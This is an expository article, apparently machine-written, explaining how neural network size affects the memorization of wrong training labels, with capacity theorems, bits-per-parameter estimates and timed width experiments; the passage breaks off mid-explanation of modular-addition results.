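# Why larger neural networks memorize incorrect labels faster and more completely

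## What it means for a network to memorize an incorrect label

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. It learns to tell cats from dogs from a training set, rather than from rules written by programmers. Each example in the training set pairs an input with a label, the answer the network should give. Large training sets almost always contain some wrong labels, and a network can learn to reproduce these too. Larger networks often learn more of the wrong labels, and in fewer passes over the data.

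The effect drew wide attention after Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in a standard image collection with a random one (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016). Several ordinary networks still learned nearly all of the labels, even though these had no connection with the pictures. Researchers usually call this memorization, but they use the word for several different measurements, and some rise while others fall as networks grow. The claim that larger networks memorize wrong labels faster and more completely is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measurement.

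### How a network learns from labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Higham and Higham (2018) build a very small one in *Deep Learning*. Their training set is ten points on a map, which might represent successful and unsuccessful oil-drilling sites. The network receives a site's two coordinates and passes them through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed curved function to the sum. The last layer has two units, one per category, and the larger output determines the classification. The weights and biases are the network's 23 parameters, the only values that training changes.

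Training starts from arbitrary parameter values and a cost, a number that grows with the distance between the network's outputs and the labels. The gradient of the cost lists, for each parameter, how steeply the cost would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way:

p → p − η ∇Cost(p)

Here p stands for all the parameters, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over a large training set takes a lot of computation, so each step normally uses a small random batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the training set, using each example once. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps.

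The training procedure doesn't check whether a label is true. The label affects training only through the loss function, so a cat photo labeled "dog" pushes the parameters toward the output "dog" just as a real dog photo does.

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. Training accuracy is measured on the training set, where a prediction counts as correct if it matches the given label, even if that label is wrong. Test accuracy is measured on examples kept out of training, normally with true labels. Zhang and colleagues showed how much the two can differ using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images. One of their networks, trained on the true labels, reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. When trained on random labels, the same design again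 reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing.

Network size can mean width (the number of units in a layer), depth (the number of layers, not counting the input) or the total number of parameters. In a network where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, connecting two layers of 512 units takes 512 × 512 weights and 512 biases, or 262,656 parameters. Doubling the width of both layers roughly quadruples that number, while each extra layer of 512 units adds another 262,656 parameters. The simplest network that Zhang and colleagues trained had one internal layer of 512 units and 1,209,866 parameters. A version with three such layers had 1,735,178 parameters, or 2 × 262,656 more. Both had many times more parameters than CIFAR-10 has training labels. An overparameterized network has more than enough parameters to fit every training label.

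### Random errors and systematic errors

Label noise means wrong labels in a training set, whatever their cause. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines it as an observed label that differs from the clean one. Whether the errors follow a pattern matters a great deal for memorization, but this definition leaves that out.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 cat photos and 1,000 dog photos, and 100 of the cat photos are labeled "dog". If those 100 were chosen at random, the errors are random, so nothing in a photo indicates whether its label is wrong, and studying the training set would not help predict which new photos would be mislabeled. If instead the labeler wrote "dog" on every dark photo, and 100 of the cat photos are dark, the same number of labels are wrong but the errors are systematic. A model can learn the rule "dark means dog" and apply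 it to new photos.

The technical literature divides the ground a little differently. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, separates noise that depends only on the true class from noise that also depends on the input. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, writes the general case as

T(x) = P(observed label = k′ | true label = k, input = x)

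which is the chance that a particular input x of class k receives the label k′. For the lottery, the chance that a cat becomes a "dog" is 0.1 for every cat photo. For the labeler who goes by darkness, it is 1 for dark cats and 0 for the rest.

Human labeling errors mostly fall somewhere between random and patterned. Liu shows ten similar cat photos from CIFAR-10, some of them mislabeled by paid online workers, and suggests that error rates may be higher for rare images because people find them harder to recognize. If workers mislabel dark cats 30% of the time, a model can learn that labels for dark cats are less reliable, but the best guess for any one of those labels is still "cat". Random errors can also create a pattern. If 60% of all cat images were randomly chosen and relabeled "dog", the best prediction for the label of a new cat image would be "dog".

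Many memorization experiments use random errors so that the network has to store them and can't fit them by learning a rule. The stated noise level can differ from the share of labels that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues corrupt a label by drawing a class at random, which sometimes gives the true class, so 50% corruption on ten classes leaves about 45% of the labels wrong. Liu and Lu (2026), who train small networks on modular arithmetic in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, exclude the right answer from the draw, so 50% corruption would make 50% of their labels wrong.

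### Three quantities called memorization

*What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) tabulates six definitions of memorization from earlier work. For wrong labels, the quantity closest to everyday usage is noisy-label fit, the share of wrongly labeled training examples on which the model outputs the wrong label. Overall training accuracy is a poor guide to noisy-label fit. In the cat and dog example, a model that gives the true answer for all 2,000 photos has a training accuracy of 95% and a noisy-label fit of zero. Liu and Lu avoid the problem by reporting accuracy on clean and noisy training labels separately. A network that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, is said to interpolate the data.

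The memorization score asks about the effect of a single example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the first formal definition. For an example with input x and label y in a training set S,

score = P(output on x is y, after training on S) − P(output on x is y, after training on S without this example)

The probabilities are taken over the random parts of training, such as the initial parameter values. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Measuring the score takes many training runs, whereas measuring noisy-label fit takes one. Research on language models makes a similar distinction. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts recollection-based memorization, which can be measured with only the trained model and the text in question, with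 counterfactual memorization, which requires retraining without that text.

Correctly labeled examples can also have high memorization scores. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found both mislabeled images and merely unusual ones among those with high scores. Feldman's theory explains why both kinds score highly. If someone labels an ordinary tabby "dog", hundreds of other tabbies in the training set suggest "cat", so a network has to memorize the wrong label to fit it. If the set contains a single hairless cat, the rest of the data may give no usable hint about its label, and a network then has to memorize that label whether it is right or wrong. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that much of the literature groups such rare but valid examples with errors. The objection is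 fair, so an average memorization score over a whole training set is weak evidence about wrong labels in particular.

Agreement with a supervisor's mistakes is measured on new inputs. The supervisor is whoever or whatever produced the training labels, which may be a person or a less capable model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones, measures how often the two give the same answer on test inputs, first overall and then only where the supervisor is wrong. The paper calls this imitation, but people often mean the same thing when they describe a model as "memorizing its labelers' errors." Imitation doesn't require storing particular examples, since a model may pick up a supervisor's habits within a single epoch.

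The three quantities can differ widely in the cat photo example. Suppose one large network interpolates the lottery labels and another interpolates the labels based on darkness. The first network mistakes 5% of new cats for dogs, and the second outputs "dog" for 98% of new dark cats. Suppose also that each labeler uses the same method to label new photos. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows from the definitions.

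| Quantity | Lottery labels (random errors) | "Dark means dog" (systematic errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-label fit | 100% | 100% |
| Memorization score of a typical wrongly labeled cat | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 |
| Agreement with the labeler's mistakes on new cats | 5% | 98% |

If 100 cats are mislabeled because they are dark, removing one from the training set changes almost nothing, because the other 99 still support the same rule. If the mislabeled cats were instead chosen at random, removing one would change the network's answer for that cat, since everything else in the data favors "cat". Fitting every incorrect label is therefore a sign of storage only when the errors are random. A network far too small to store 100 arbitrary labels could still fit 100 systematic ones by learning to detect darkness.

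Averaged over the wrongly labeled examples, the memorization score in the table equals the expected noisy-label fit minus the rate at which networks predict the same wrong labels without having trained on those examples. This rate is small for random errors, so the score and the fit are nearly equal. The corresponding rate for correct labels is large, and subtracting it lowers the score more as networks get better at generalizing. Lukasik and colleagues' finding that larger classifiers have lower scores on most examples is therefore consistent with the evidence that larger networks fit more wrong labels.

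Networks that fit the same incorrect labels on the training set can still disagree on new inputs. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks of the same design on one random labeling of CIFAR-10, each from different starting parameters. The networks converged to almost identical predictions on the training images. On new images, they grew more confident and disagreed with one another more as training went on.

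### Speed and completeness

"Faster" and "more completely" are separate claims about how networks fit noisy labels. Completeness is the fit a network finally reaches, and speed is measured by the number of exposures or gradient steps it needs to reach a given fit. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022), a study of language models, defines M(f) as the share of training items that a model f reproduces, and T(N, τ) as the smallest number of exposures per example after which a model with N parameters has M(f) of at least τ. If M counts only incorrect labels, "faster" means that T falls as N rises with τ held fixed, and "more completely" means that the final value of M rises with N.

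A network can memorize incorrect labels faster than another without memorizing them more completely, and vice versa. For example, a small network might fit 60% of the wrong labels after 5 epochs but never get past 70%, while a large one needs 10 epochs to reach 60% but ends at 100%. The large network memorizes more completely, but it is slower if speed is measured by the time taken to fit a fraction τ = 0.6 of the wrong labels. At τ = 0.9, the small network's speed is undefined because it never fits that many. Networks that all reach 100% are equally complete, so only speed can distinguish them.

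When training time is limited, a network that stops short of 100% training accuracy may be too small to memorize the labels, or it may only have needed longer. Attri and Guth, for example, compare eight widths, the largest 128 times the smallest, and end each run at 100% training accuracy or after 100 epochs. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) includes both size and training time in its notion of effective capacity, which covers whatever a network can reach under a particular training procedure. Adding units raises effective capacity, and so does training for longer.

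Comparisons of memorization speed also depend on whether it is measured in steps, epochs or computation. Doubling the training set at a fixed batch size doubles the steps in an epoch, but the network still trains on each example once per epoch. A wider network does more arithmetic per step, so it may use more computation even if it needs fewer epochs.

The claim that larger networks memorize incorrect labels more completely rests on results about how many labels a network can hold and on final accuracies. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, for example, five networks of 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters all fitted at least 99.3% of the random CIFAR-10 labels. Final accuracies don't show which sizes learn faster, so evidence on speed has to come from timed runs, and not all of these involve wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues found that adding units reduces the epochs needed to fit the data,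 up to a limit, but in their timed runs random noise replaced some of the images, not the labels. Tirumala and colleagues timed the learning of ordinary text. Liu and Lu timed the learning of wrong labels and found that wider networks fitted them in fewer epochs. Each of their gradient steps uses the whole training set, so the number of epochs equals both the number of steps and the number of times the network sees each example.

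## How many arbitrary labels a network can store

A network can fit random labels only by storing them, so the experiment by Zhang and colleagues also measures capacity. It follows the randomization test from statistics, changing only the labels between two training runs. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the original labels, though the researchers had expected it to stall or slow down sharply.

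### Fitting random labels

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" tested small versions of Inception and Alexnet, two image classifiers that scan a picture for local patterns, and plain networks with one or three internal layers. Every network fitted nearly all of the random labels on CIFAR-10. The smallest, with one internal layer and about 1.2 million parameters, had the poorest fit at 99.34%, which left about 330 of the 50,000 labels unfitted.

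ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 classes. Inception V3, a larger network, fitted 95.20% of the random labels there, while guessing would match 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues did not tune the training settings for random labels, so the network may have failed to fit the other 4.8% because of those settings rather than a lack of capacity.

Real label noise usually affects only some labels. To imitate this, "Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" randomized each CIFAR-10 label with probability p and varied p from 0 to 1. The networks fitted every training label at every value of p, though training took longer as p rose. They could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise, and began to do so sooner than with randomly labeled real images, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than real images of the same class,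 such as cats, do.

Regularizers, which are training techniques meant to discourage this kind of fitting, did little to stop it at their usual strengths. With weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero, Inception and the three-layer network still fitted 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels and the one-layer network fitted 99.21%, but Alexnet failed to converge. Inception still fitted 99.28% of the labels when trained for longer on randomly flipped and rotated copies of the pictures. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 87.81% with weight decay and 91.18% with weight decay plus dropout, which switches off random units during training.

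### Why 2n + d parameters are enough

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one internal layer can assign any labels to any n distinct inputs using 2n + d parameters, where d is how many numbers make up each input. The labels are numbers, so ten classes can be 0 to 9. The network uses ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

c(z) = w₁·max(a·z − b₁, 0) + w₂·max(a·z − b₂, 0) + … + wₙ·max(a·z − bₙ, 0)

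The construction first reduces each input z to a single number by multiplying each of its d numbers by a weight and adding the results. Because the inputs are distinct, we can choose the weights, written a, so that the n sums all differ, and then sort them as x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.

The construction then places one threshold b just below each total, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on. A unit outputs zero for every input whose total lies below its threshold. The input with the smallest total therefore activates only unit 1, the next activates units 1 and 2, and the last activates all n.

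This staircase makes it easy to find the output weights w. Suppose three inputs have totals 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The weights must satisfy

0.5·w₁ = 1

1.5·w₁ + 0.5·w₂ = 0

2.5·w₁ + 1.5·w₂ + 0.5·w₃ = 1

The first line gives w₁ = 2, the second then gives w₂ = −6, and the third gives w₃ = 10. If the third label were 0, w₃ would be 8 and the other two weights would stay the same. Each unit corrects the earlier units' error on one more input, so the network can fit any labels.

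The construction uses d weights in a, n thresholds and n output weights, for a total of 2n + d parameters. The experimenters cropped the CIFAR-10 pictures to 28 × 28 pixels, each with three color values, so d = 2,352. The construction can fit any labeling of all 50,000 pictures with 102,352 parameters, about a twelfth as many as the smallest network in the experiments had. However, its internal layer needs 50,000 units, all sharing the same weights a.

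### Fewer units, and how many bits each weight must hold

Adding a second internal layer greatly reduces the number of units needed. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, proved that two internal layers of about 2√N units each can fit any N distinct inputs with one numerical label each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, two layers of 448 units are enough. They also proved that for networks with two internal layers to fit every such dataset, the number of units must grow at least as fast as √N.

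The number of units grows with the square root of the number of labels, but the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of labels, because two adjacent layers of 2√N units have 4N connections between them. Yun and colleagues' network has 4N + (2d + 6)√N + 1 parameters in total, or about 1.25 million for CIFAR-10.

A cleverer design can store the labels with far fewer parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to memorize N labels if no two inputs are too close together. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) describes a related construction for evenly spaced inputs, in which width² × depth² must be on the order of N log C for C classes. Doubling the width at a fixed depth then roughly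 quadruples the number of labels the network can hold.

The very small networks work only because their weights are extremely precise, and a counting argument shows why. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A random label from ten classes carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits. A network with p parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(p·b) different settings, and each setting produces one labeling of the training set. To be able to produce every labeling of n inputs in k classes, it needs

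p·b ≥ n·log₂ k

With ordinary 32-bit numbers, a network of any design needs at least 5,191 parameters to store the random CIFAR-10 labels. A network with √50,000 ≈ 224 parameters would need more than 740 bits for each one. Vardi and colleagues prove that networks need such high precision whenever the number of parameters grows more slowly than the number of labels. Real networks store their weights at a fixed precision, so their capacity can grow at most in proportion to their number of parameters.

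### What training finds

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds a solution that memorizes the labels. The proofs construct the weights by solving equations that use all the labels at once. Yun and colleagues also prove a result about training, but it covers only runs that start close to a solution that fits every label. In that case, gradient descent quickly finds a nearby point with a much smaller error.

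Yun and colleagues also showed that a single internal layer of 4N/d + 4C units can memorize N inputs in C classes if the inputs have no special alignment, such as three points of a plane lying on one line. For CIFAR-10 that is 126 units. The one-layer network that reached 99.34% had 512, so a perfect fit very probably existed, but training still missed a few hundred labels.

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured how many examples a network can fit with ordinary training. They trained a network on a small sample, and if it reached 100% training accuracy, they reinitialized it and trained it on a larger sample. When a network failed, they gave it three more attempts before recording its limit. They also checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss, so that they wouldn't mistake unfinished training for a limit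 on what the network could fit.

Their main test used 20 million synthetic pictures in ten classes. With random labels, the networks fitted far fewer pictures than they had parameters, and far fewer than they did with the true labels. The number they could fit still grew roughly linearly with the number of parameters. This is better evidence about size than the theorems because training actually found these solutions.

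The number of bits in a set of labels is only an approximate measure of how hard the set is to store. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues randomly merged the 100 classes of another image collection, CIFAR-100, into fewer classes. As the number of classes rose, each random label carried more bits, yet the networks could fit more randomly labeled pictures. The researchers suggest that with few classes, many dissimilar pictures must share a label, which goes against the network's tendency to group similar ones.

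### Measured storage per parameter

The most direct measurements of storage come from transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers, including a series of small ones on sequences of random tokens. Tokens are normally words or parts of words, but here they were arbitrary symbols. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities (11 bits), for a total of 704 bits per sequence. The researchers measured memorization as the number of bits in the data minus the number needed to encode the data with the trained model's help. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then leveled off at the model's capacity.

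The plateau rose in proportion to the parameter count, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Across sixteen network shapes, it averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when training used 16-bit numbers and 3.83 when it used 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision added only 9%, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because gradient descent may miss better solutions.

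Other estimates are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter when models trained on each fact 1,000 times. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits didn't reduce this, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could memorize a set of random facts without a mistake. They showed each fact to a network up to 40,000 times and searched widely for good training settings. On their six largest datasets, the smallest successful networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, counting every parameter.

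Their main result is that the number of facts a network can hold grows exponentially with its width, but this comparison leaves the embedding table out of the network's size. The table holds a separate list of numbers for each name in the data, so it grows with the dataset. At the largest size, it made up 99% of all parameters. When the table is included, storage per parameter levels off near 2 bits.

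*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) provides the closest match to storing wrong labels, because its networks had to store a single random label for each input. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter, with an interval of 0.766 to 0.825. The networks had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and were trained with both dropout and strong weight decay, which probably lowered the figure.

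*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports that transformers stored 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter when trained on random strings of 100 binary digits. Some strings appeared far more often than others, and the rarest appeared at most a few dozen times. Larger models needed fewer repetitions to memorize each string.

| Study | What the network stored | Training conditions | Bits per parameter |
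|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | One million steps | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Synthetic facts | 1,000 exposures per fact | About 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, with no mistakes allowed | Up to 40,000 exposures, heavy tuning | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per input | Up to 5,000 epochs, dropout, strong weight decay | 0.785 |
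| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | Few exposures for rare strings | 0.5 to 1 |

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in training and in what each study counted as stored. Basareh and colleagues summarize a result from *Physics of Language Models* in which cutting exposures per fact from 1,000 to 100 halved the figure to 1 bit. In their own experiments, they repeated the search while tuning only the learning rate and batch size. The number of non-embedding parameters then had to grow about as the number of facts to the power 1.5, so larger datasets appeared to need disproportionately more parameters.

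Despite the different rates, Morris and colleagues, Song and Ye, and Nguyen and colleagues all found that capacity grows nearly in proportion to the number of parameters. Doubling the width of every layer should therefore roughly quadruple the number of arbitrary labels the network can store.

### Reading random labels from a network trained on true ones

Training a whole network on random labels shows how much it can store, but not how much it stores during normal training. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure storage during normal training in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image a fixed random label in addition to its true one. The main network learned only the true labels. An extra output layer, the head, learned to predict the random labels from the network's last internal layer, without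 changing the network beneath it.

The head can succeed only if the network's internal description of each picture contains details specific to that picture. With a transformer trained on ImageNet and 100,000 different random labels, the head got about 70% right. A head attached to the untrained network failed, so the result depended on what the network had learned.

Becker and colleagues trained a series of increasingly wide image classifiers on CIFAR-100, with 10,000 different random labels, and found that the head's accuracy rose with width. In narrow networks, the head could not predict many of the labels, but beyond a certain width it reached 100%. A wider network also gives the head more inputs, and therefore more weights, which could explain some of the rise. But when the researchers trained the entire network on random labels, its accuracy across widths correlated strongly with the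 head's.

Regularization can keep a high-capacity network from fitting wrong labels. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues gave 10% of ImageNet pictures wrong labels and varied the strength of weight decay. With strong weight decay, the network fit almost none of the wrong labels. The regularizers in the 2016 experiments had much weaker effects, but those experiments used them at default strengths.

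The head's accuracy also measures something different from the memorization score. The correlation between the two was only 0.08 across individual CIFAR-100 images. The score subtracts how well an image's label can be predicted from the other examples, which is no better than chance when the label is random.

### How much room wrong labels take up

Suppose that all 50,000 labels in a ten-class training set are random. As calculated above, a network needs about 166,000 bits to store them.

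Now suppose that a known rule gives the right label for 90% of the images and the other 5,000 have random wrong labels. The network can use the rule and store only the exceptions. It has to record which images are exceptions, which takes

50,000 × [0.1·log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9·log₂(1/0.9)] ≈ 23,450 bits

The network also has to store which of the nine wrong classes each exception has, which takes 5,000 × log₂ 9 ≈ 15,850 bits. The total is about 39,300 bits, less than a quarter of what the fully random labels require. Each exception takes nearly 8 bits, compared with 3.3 for a label in the random set, because the network must also store which images are exceptions.

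Dividing by the measured storage rates gives rough parameter counts:

| Bits stored per parameter | Parameters for 50,000 random labels | Parameters for 5,000 random exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 330,000 | 79,000 |
| 0.785 | 210,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 83,000 | 20,000 |
| 3.6 | 46,000 | 11,000 |

The counts for the exceptions leave out the parameters that hold the rule. They also assume that the network stores exceptions as compactly as an ideal code would, that training finds such a solution, and that rates measured on small transformers apply to image classifiers. No experiment described here tests the last assumption directly. Systematic errors might need far fewer parameters.

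Under these assumptions, capacity alone can make a larger network memorize more completely. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 10,000 spare parameters can store 20,000 bits, which is enough for about 2,200 of the 5,000 exceptions, a noisy-label fit of 44%. With 20,000 spare parameters, it could fit all of them.

Ordinary image classifiers are much larger than this. Even at 0.5 bits per parameter, the 1.2-million-parameter network could hold about 600,000 bits, about fifteen times the space required for the exceptions. If one such network fits more wrong CIFAR-10 labels than another, the cause is probably a difference in training length or regularization, since both networks have more than enough capacity. Capacity matters more for larger datasets. With 10% random errors among ImageNet's 1.28 million labels, storing the exceptions takes about 1.9 million bits, or between 500,000 and 4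 million parameters.

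## Experiments that time how networks of different widths fit wrong labels

Networks large enough to fit all their wrong labels can still fit them at different speeds. To measure this, researchers train networks of different widths on the same data and count the epochs each one takes to fit the wrong labels.

### Epochs to a perfect fit

Arpit and colleagues timed how long networks with two hidden layers took to reach 100% training accuracy on 50,000 examples. They varied the number of units per layer and the share of inputs replaced with random noise.

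Wider networks needed fewer epochs to fit the training set, with or without noise. On clean data, adding units stopped helping at a fairly small width. With noise in the training set, the gap between narrow and wide networks was larger, and adding units helped up to a greater width. Arpit and colleagues conclude that a smaller network is enough for real data. Examples that follow a pattern can share the units that detect it, while each noisy example needs some storage of its own.

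Because this experiment replaced the inputs with noise and not the labels, it shows how width affects memorizing arbitrary input-label pairs, but not how it affects learning exceptions to a rule. A network has to fit a mislabeled 7 despite the pattern in all the other 7s, but no such pattern conflicts with a label attached to static.

The required width also depends on the kind of noise. Attri and Guth trained networks for at most 100 epochs on either real pictures with random labels or images made of random pixels. In both cases, larger training sets required wider networks. With a fixed batch size, the required width grew roughly as the number of examples to the power 0.4 for random labels, and to the power 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels. Sixteen times as many examples would then require about three times the width for random labels, but four to seven times for random pixels.

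Attri and Guth also adjusted the learning rate and starting weights to each width, using a rule meant to let one setting suit networks of every size. Without such a rule, a learning rate that suits wide networks better could make them look faster. They give detailed epoch counts for only one width. For that width, they estimated from fitted curves that reaching 95% training accuracy on all of CIFAR-10 takes about 36 epochs with random labels and 12 with true ones.

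The effect of dataset size is less clear. Arpit and colleagues found that noisy data took more epochs to fit as the training set grew. Attri and Guth found the opposite with random labels, which took about 59 epochs to fit with 3,125 pictures and 36 with 50,000. The cause of the disagreement is unknown. Arpit and colleagues used fully connected networks, while Attri and Guth used convolutional ones, which scan a picture for local patterns. Attri and Guth also ran each configuration only once.

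Width may help networks memorize wrong labels more than depth does. *Reason to Rote* (2025) compares two transformers trained on an addition task in which some answers were wrong. One with four layers and a width of 256 memorized every wrong answer, while one with eight layers and a width of 128 did not. But the wider network also had about twice as many parameters in its layers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of total size.

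### Patterns first, wrong labels later

Arpit and colleagues also studied what a network learns first. They replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fitted the wrong labels. The networks evidently learned the patterns that pictures share before they memorized the exceptions.

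A second experiment supports this. Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks for one epoch, each from different starting weights. On real data, nearly all the networks got certain examples right and certain others wrong, so some examples were easier than others. On noise, the examples differed much less in difficulty. With random labels, they still differed by more than chance would produce, which suggests that the networks used some shared patterns even there.

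Held-out accuracy gives only indirect evidence about when a network fits its wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured noisy-label fit after every epoch. They trained a network with two internal layers of 512 units on MNIST in batches of 256, and drew each wrong label at random from the nine other digits. These are averages over ten runs:

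| Wrong labels in the training set | Mislabeled pictures given their true label at epoch 5 | Epochs to fit 10% of wrong labels | Epochs to fit 50% | Epochs to fit 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 |
| 40% | 95.7% | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 |
| 60% | 93.8% | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| 80% | 82.8% | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 |

At epoch 5 the networks had fitted at most 3% of the wrong labels. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, they classified most of the mislabeled pictures as their true digit, because the true digit was still the most common label among pictures of that digit. The last wrong labels took much longer to fit than the first, so in comparisons of speed, the time to fit half the wrong labels is a poor guide to the time to fit nearly all of them.

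### Wrong answers in modular addition

Liu and Lu timed how networks of many widths fit wrong labels in modular addition, a task with an exact rule. Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so with 113 positions numbered 0 to 112, adding 100 and 20 gives 7. Half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 6,400, formed the training set. Liu and Lu assigned wrong answers to up to 80% of these pairs, drawing each answer at random from the other 112 numbers. Their networks had one internal layer of 17 to 4,097 units, or between 5,900 and 1.39 million parameters.

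Wider networks reached high training accuracy in fewer epochs with each of three optimizers (Adam, AdamW and Muon), which use different rules for turning gradients into parameter changes. These runs are better evidence about wrong labels than Arpit and colleagues' timings, but they come from small networks on an artificial task. Liu and Lu present them as learning curves, without a formula linking speed to width.

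Surprisingly, the networks fitted wrong labels sooner than correct ones in the early epochs. The difference was modest, and it was larger when fewer labels were wrong. It appeared both in networks that eventually fitted every label and in networks that never did.

Width alone did not guarantee a complete fit. One network with 2,049 units had about 695,000 parameters, more than 100 for each training example. Trained with Adam and weight decay, it did not fit all the wrong labels when 30% of the training labels were wrong. With stronger weight decay, networks had to be wider to fit every label.

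The network's design can also rule out a complete fit at any width. Liu and Lu built a version that used the same weights for both numbers, so it always gave 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same answer. Random errors often give these two sums different answers, so the network couldn't fit both. When they gave each such pair the same wrong answer, networks above a certain width fitted all the wrong answers.

### Why the order of learning differs

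The experiments agree that wider networks fit noise in fewer epochs, but they disagree about whether correct or wrong labels come first.

| Experiment | Task | Examples per gradient step | Wrong labels | Fitted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arpit and colleagues | Digits and small photos | A random batch | 20% to 80% | Correct labels |
| Baygorrea and Gomes | Digits | 256 | 20% to 80% | Correct labels, by several epochs |
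| Liu and Lu, main experiment | Addition modulo 113 | The whole training set | Up to 80% | Wrong labels, by a small margin |
| Liu and Lu, MNIST check | Digits | The whole training set | 5% and 20% | Wrong labels after one step, correct labels after two |

The noise is an unlikely explanation. All these experiments used random errors, and the amounts overlap. That leaves the batches and the task.

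Liu and Lu favor batch size as the explanation. When each step uses the whole training set, every step pushes the network toward the same wrong labels. Small batches contain different wrong labels each time, so a step that helps fit one batch may not help with the next. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on an analysis of gradients rather than a comparison of batch sizes in the addition task. The next section covers the mathematics.

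Their MNIST check was meant to show that the effect extends beyond arithmetic. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels after one step and only 2.86% of the correct ones. However, Baygorrea and Gomes point out that noisy-label fit has a chance level, the fit expected if the predictions do not depend on which labels are wrong. This network gave the true digit for about 3% of pictures and a wrong digit for about 97%. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, as in the main experiment, about 97/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels would match by chance. With 20% of labels wrong, the chance level is again 10.8% and the network matched 10.75%.

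The check therefore gives no evidence that the network memorized anything in its first step. After the second step, it matched 46% of the correct labels, while its 6% match on the wrong ones was again about chance. The network fit the correct labels first here even though every step used the whole training set.

Chance can't explain the result for modular addition, because random guesses would match fewer than 1% of the wrong answers, but a difference between the tasks might. Images of the same digit share shapes that a network can learn within a few steps. The rule for modular addition is much harder to find. Liu and Lu's networks quickly reached 100% training accuracy, but their accuracy on new sums rose much later. Until a network finds the rule, it can't predict correct answers any better than wrong ones, so it has to store both. If this explanation is right, networks learn patterns first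 only when the patterns are easier to learn than the individual labels are to store. Training on modular addition in small batches would help to separate the two explanations.

### A correct rule beneath the memorized errors

Networks trained with 80% wrong answers did badly on new sums, but Liu and Lu found that they had learned addition anyway. Each unit in these networks has three lists of 113 weights: one for the first number a, one for the second number b and one for the answer c. For units that square their input, earlier mathematicians had worked out an exact solution in which each list is a wave:

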